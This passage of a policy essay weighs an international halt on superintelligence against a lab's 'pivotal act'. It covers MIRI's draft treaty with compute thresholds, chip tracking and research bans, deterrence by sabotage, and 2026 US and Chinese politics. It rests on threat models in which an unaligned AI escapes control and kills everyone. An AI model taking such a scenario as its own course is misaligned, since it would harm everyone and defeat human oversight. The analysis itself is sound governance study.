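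Building safety up in small steps therefore doesn't require one very strong act, but people have to keep improving alignment and defence faster than dangerous capability spreads. The improvements also have to reach careless builders or protect everyone else from them. Carlsmith and Buterin both want more time for this. Carlsmith thinks people will need as much time as possible if alignment is hard, though he notes that holding back the AIs that drive the safety loop also slows the loop. Buterin would rather see superintelligence arrive in ten years than in three, and in thirty rather than ten. He thinks the least intrusive and most robust way to slow the riskiest work is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and that technology for securing computers against attack would also help inspectors verify compliance. He worries most about armed forces and their contractors, which he expects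 to push hard for an exemption.

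## Whether an international halt would do the same job

Yudkowsky argues in item 4 of his list that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. People who campaign for an international halt are trying to bring about that exception. They want nobody to build an AI that can overpower every rival, so they don't need such an AI themselves, or defences that could withstand one.

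In 2021 Yudkowsky thought governments could not manage an international halt. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a questioner asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He said they were technical, and that even a handful of major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it, could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. The questioner replied that this sounded like a large failure of coordination. That seems right, because whether governments can stop every builder on Earth depends mostly on how many of them join in and how much force they will use.

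### What the pessimists now propose

In a March 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky asked governments for the willingness he had thought they lacked, calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that countries should be prepared to enforce the ban by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Early in 2024, MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of alignment research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one.

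Yudkowsky thinks people should stop and use the extra time to make human beings more intelligent before they continue. He thinks neither pure theory nor experiments on weak, safe systems will be enough to solve alignment. In an online comment, he corrected somebody who had said he expected people to use the time to solve alignment on paper, and gave his message to humanity as "back off and augment". Asked how the enhanced people would then solve the problem, he said that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment further.

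Other participants were unconvinced. One asked why enhanced people would care about the wishes of those who came before them. Another argued that anyone who distrusts AIs because nobody can analyse them should also distrust people with an IQ above 300 and the usual human desire for status. A defender of enhancement answered that humans already care about one another to some extent and probably still would unless the method radically rearranged their brains, whereas a language model may write kind sentences without having anything like kindness. That is a reasonable case for modest enhancement, but it is much less reassuring about a long series of enhancements, like the one in which Cederborg's imagined group discovered that its values had changed.

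This is only a partial break with the pivotal act. Enhancing human intelligence is Arbital's first example of a potential pivotal act, and a lasting halt would meet the demand in item 6. Yudkowsky has given up the plan in which a small group uses a powerful AI to carry out such an act, but he still believes in the danger. This suggests that his case for doom does not depend on a laboratory winning. It is weaker evidence that his case does not depend on any decisive settlement, because he has replaced one such settlement with another.

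### Limits on training and chips

The most detailed plan comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet want such a treaty, and they suggest approaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

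The United States and China would lead the coalition. By one estimate, an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pact between the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would have to agree on every new policy, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day.

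The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what the finished AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They call their thresholds guesses and deliberately set them low.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval needed | About a week's work for 16 H100 chips |
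| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Models of this size have so far seemed harmless at the lower end |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology | DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as many, and GPT-4 about 21 times |
| Over 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned | Between 50 and 100 existing models were already over 10²⁴ in mid-2025 |

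Owners would have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips designed for AI, to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anybody could keep a smaller group without supervision. Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hobbyist could hardly break the main limit by accident, and a smuggler would have to combine many groups.

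Governments would also have to find the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would fail because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. They propose that intelligence agencies and police combine supply-chain records, electricity use, informers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would then keep continuous access to the declared sites, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that report what a chip is doing. In an online discussion of such treaties, one sceptic predicted that both countries would build hidden data centres anyway, and another commenter replied that each would struggle to hide them from the other's secret services, even before any inspectors arrived. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and few companies can make the chips. Most AI chips come from Taiwan,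 whose status makes any treaty awkward. However, Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it doesn't belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These rules are less strict than the exception in item 4. Factories could keep making AI chips, and presumably better ones, as long as inspectors knew where the chips went. A country that openly broke the agreement would then already have the machines it needed. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and factories instead, which might leave a violator a decade or more from success. They chose the milder rule so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on the coalition to intervene quickly.

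Existing models are a more serious gap. Nobody can recall published weights, so the draft restricts only further training on them. This is enough if no model already in circulation is dangerous. Scher and colleagues warn that once people have trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments will need much more intrusive controls on both running and training models. That point may be close. According to Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors, a delay that makes sense only if the models already contribute to that research. The stock of models outside anybody's control also keeps growing. On 1 December 2026, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters.

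### Limits on research

A limit on computing power restricts AI capabilities less each year if people keep finding more efficient ways to train AIs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year, which is close to the eight-month halving time worked out earlier from two models. At that rate, an AI trained at the legal maximum three years from now would match one that takes 27 times as many operations today. After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 do now. The coalition would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

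Sudden advances would be worse, because inspectors would have little warning. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. A new approach that needed far fewer chips could make chip inspections useless. In the discussion about hidden data centres, a commenter also pointed out that developers had created the first reasoning models mostly by giving existing models additional training that took little computation. The cap on further training addresses this, but only for methods that need more than 10²³ operations.

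The draft therefore bans research that advances general AI or that would help people evade the inspections. Above 10²² operations, developers could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and collect intelligence on the rest.

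The ban on research into better algorithms is probably the weakest part of the plan. An algorithm can be a page of notes, which is much easier to hide than a data centre that uses as much power as a town. Companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so outsiders might not know what to look for. But an imperfect ban could still be useful, because researchers without a large cluster to test their ideas on would make slow progress. If the ban reduced the annual improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the gain over three years would shrink from 27-fold to 1.7-fold. Inspectors could then lower the limits on computing power to compensate. In an emergency, the technical body's director could do this at once, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

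### Enforcement against holdouts

The measures for finding secret projects do nothing about a country that openly refuses to comply. The coalition would first deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to every country outside the agreement. It would then impose visa bans and economic sanctions, and after that its members could use other means to disrupt a project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues justify this by comparing a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a large nuclear war.

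The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states low. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Four exceptions in half a century are a success for a treaty on nuclear weapons, but under the lethality premise, even one would be too many for a treaty on superintelligence. However, a country outside the AI treaty would need thousands of advanced chips, which it could not easily make for itself.

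Wentworth's case for a lone laboratory depended on joint action being nearly impossible. If a coalition has to bomb a data centre in a country that refuses to join the halt, it faces some of the same hostility as a laboratory that melts other people's chips. But the United States and China already have armed forces, sanctions and recognised ways of threatening one another, so they would not need an untested AI to supply the force.

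### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues set no end date for the halt and think it might last decades. They suggest that governments could lift it once alignment researchers had been solving relevant problems for several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse. By then, governments should also have set up a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. They think a five-year halt might greatly reduce the danger but might not be enough.

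They do not want to shorten the halt by having AIs do the alignment research, for much the same reasons that Carlsmith lists as objections to his own plan. Those reasons are sound when applied to a company in a race, but less persuasive when applied to a coalition that could stop for years to inspect the results. The draft's ban on training would prevent even that coalition from trying until the halt was nearly over.

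Hidden projects limit how long the coalition should wait. Suppose its chance of building a safe superintelligence is 50% today, research raises this by two percentage points a year, and success would end the danger. Suppose also that each year there is a constant chance that a hidden project kills everyone. If this chance is 1%, the coalition should wait the full 25 years until its success is certain, and humanity's overall chance of survival is 78%. If it is 3%, the coalition should build after about eight years, when its chance of success has reached two-thirds. The overall chance of survival is then 52%, barely better than the 50% from building at once. With these invented numbers, the value of the halt depends mainly on how well the inspectors do their work.

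Scher and colleagues foresee world leaders weighing the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The leaders might have poor information, and each would know that the others were making the same calculation. A rumour about a hidden cluster could then end the halt even if no such cluster existed. This is probably the best argument for spending heavily on verification.

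### Virus research as a precedent

Wentworth doubted that governments would act together on AI when they had not even banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous or contagious to study them. Yudkowsky has made a similar complaint. The comparison is discouraging because this research has few commercial backers, its dangers are easy to explain, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. If governments would not stop it, they seem unlikely to stop an industry worth trillions of dollars.

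However, the United States suspended federal funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and lifted the suspension in 2017. In May 2025, President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended such funding at home until officials had written a new policy. The order left research without federal funding to be addressed in a later plan.

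The order weakens the claim that governments can never restrict a dangerous line of research, but it gives little support to hopes for a worldwide halt. One country acted, more than five years after the pandemic began, and mostly by withdrawing its own funding. A later president can revoke the order. If governments took five years to respond to an AI disaster, and the two-year interval in item 4 were about right, the response would come too late.

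Arms control offers better precedents, and Scher and colleagues rely mostly on them. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers scrapped dozens of warships they already owned. American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the START I treaty to verify compliance. In the 1990s, governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. In all these cases, states gave up or limited their weapons because they feared each other's. AI differs in that a government may expect to gain more from superintelligence than from any warship, and may not believe it would lose control of the AI.

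### Deterrence by sabotage

States might hold each other back without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No state would try to dominate the world through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and in the extreme case they might bomb the data centres.

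The idea has an advantage over a treaty because a government can take part without believing that misalignment is a threat. It only has to fear domination by a rival, which governments already do. The idea also doesn't require rivals to trust each other. A project that might produce an uncontrollable AI looks much the same from abroad as one that might produce an overwhelmingly powerful AI that its makers can control, and rivals would have a motive to stop both.

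Critics doubt the comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence. Everybody can see a nuclear strike, but a state may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence, or whether a new training method has made a modest data centre dangerous. Sabotage can delay a project without ending it, and the victim may respond by spreading its chips among many sites or putting them underground. It can also start a war. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to stop the project before it produces superintelligence. If rivals have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, they have only a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row.

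Sabotage is better at restraining a few large states than many small builders. As the cost of building a dangerous AI falls, a saboteur has to watch more sites, and a company or criminal group may have less to fear from the threat than a government does. The draft agreement could help, since it would collect chips at a few known sites, partly so that other countries could disable them quickly. Sabotage would be a last resort against violators under a treaty, whereas without one every state would have to guess which of its rivals' projects justified an attack.

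### What a halt would change in the argument

An international halt that worked would make the no-agreement premise false, or nearly so, because the coalition would overrule any holdouts. The spread premise would not hold as long as inspectors controlled both chips and research. The single-actor premise would also fail, because governments would prevent the fatal AI without being ahead in building it. They would not need a dangerous AI to do this, so the power premise would no longer matter, except perhaps for finding projects too small for ordinary inspectors to detect.

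Advocates of a halt still need the other three premises. If a single unaligned AI could not kill everyone, if builders were unlikely to make one, or if other people's defences could stop it, there would be little reason to accept such an expensive treaty. Scher and colleagues argue against relying on defence because they expect at least one catastrophic technology to be too hard to defend against. But they argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, because governments go to great lengths to prevent far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. That is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and people who reject most of his list could accept it.

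If people ever built a superintelligence, they would still face a first critical try. Under the draft, a globally monitored project would make that try, with years of research behind it and no rival six months away. That is much better than the situation in item 4, but the project would still have only one chance, and Yudkowsky wants enhanced people to take it.

A halt also gives somebody a great deal of power. One commenter who favoured strict measures admitted that any rules that could stop people training AIs on networks of home computers seemed authoritarian. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers. They answer that a race would be worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Their draft resembles Critch's pivotal process in that many states would carry it out on their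 own territory, but only two governments would hold vetoes over it.

### Politics at the end of 2026

In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that powerful actors would not hold back, citing the open scorn some of them showed for talk of AGI safety. Few heads of leading laboratories show such scorn now. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation that would slow AI development, a sequel to his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training a powerful model, and independent testers would examine it. The government could block an unsafe model, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Amodei said that Anthropic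 had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. Phillips reports that on the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wanted shared standards so that cautious companies would not lose out to careless ones.

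In the earlier formula, these proposals would lower each builder's yearly risk without limiting the number of builders. They might also delay the leaders more than their followers. A rule that held back only American companies for 90 days per model could use up much of a several-month lead within two or three generations. Amodei's concern about authoritarian states therefore applies to his own plan too, unless other countries adopt something similar. A voluntary accord has the same weakness. In the accord that the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls and an external auditor, but did not agree to stop anything.

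In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports. The pause would last until regulators had written safety requirements. The ban would be permanent, which makes it stricter than MIRI's draft, which would end when people had learned to build superintelligence safely. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the government could break up companies that violated the law and imprison their executives for decades, but regulators would need an enforceable definition of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction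 of humanity. Since nobody could test for that safely, they treat any unauthorised training above their limits as an attempt to build one.

The bill would bind only the United States. Casar and Sanders could reduce the American contribution to the danger, but MIRI's draft estimates that they would gain about six months unless China stopped too.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before a summit in Shenzhen in November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. After the summit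 he announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

Such measures resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, in which states build confidence and exchange information. But neither government has proposed to limit what its companies can build. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety and would work on them together. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Bessent wants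 American laboratories to stay ahead, and the administration tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips days before the summit. Governments that expect the winner to take everything are close to the situation Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, in which each has a reason to sabotage the other.

Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

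American voters may change the government's position before its negotiators do. More than half of voters in an exit poll after the November elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, though their leaders had not settled what kind of AI legislation they wanted. Sanders intends to bring his bill back in January. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 290 votes needed in the House and 56 of the 67 needed in the Senate, so they would need a substantial number of Republicans even if every Democrat supported a ban.
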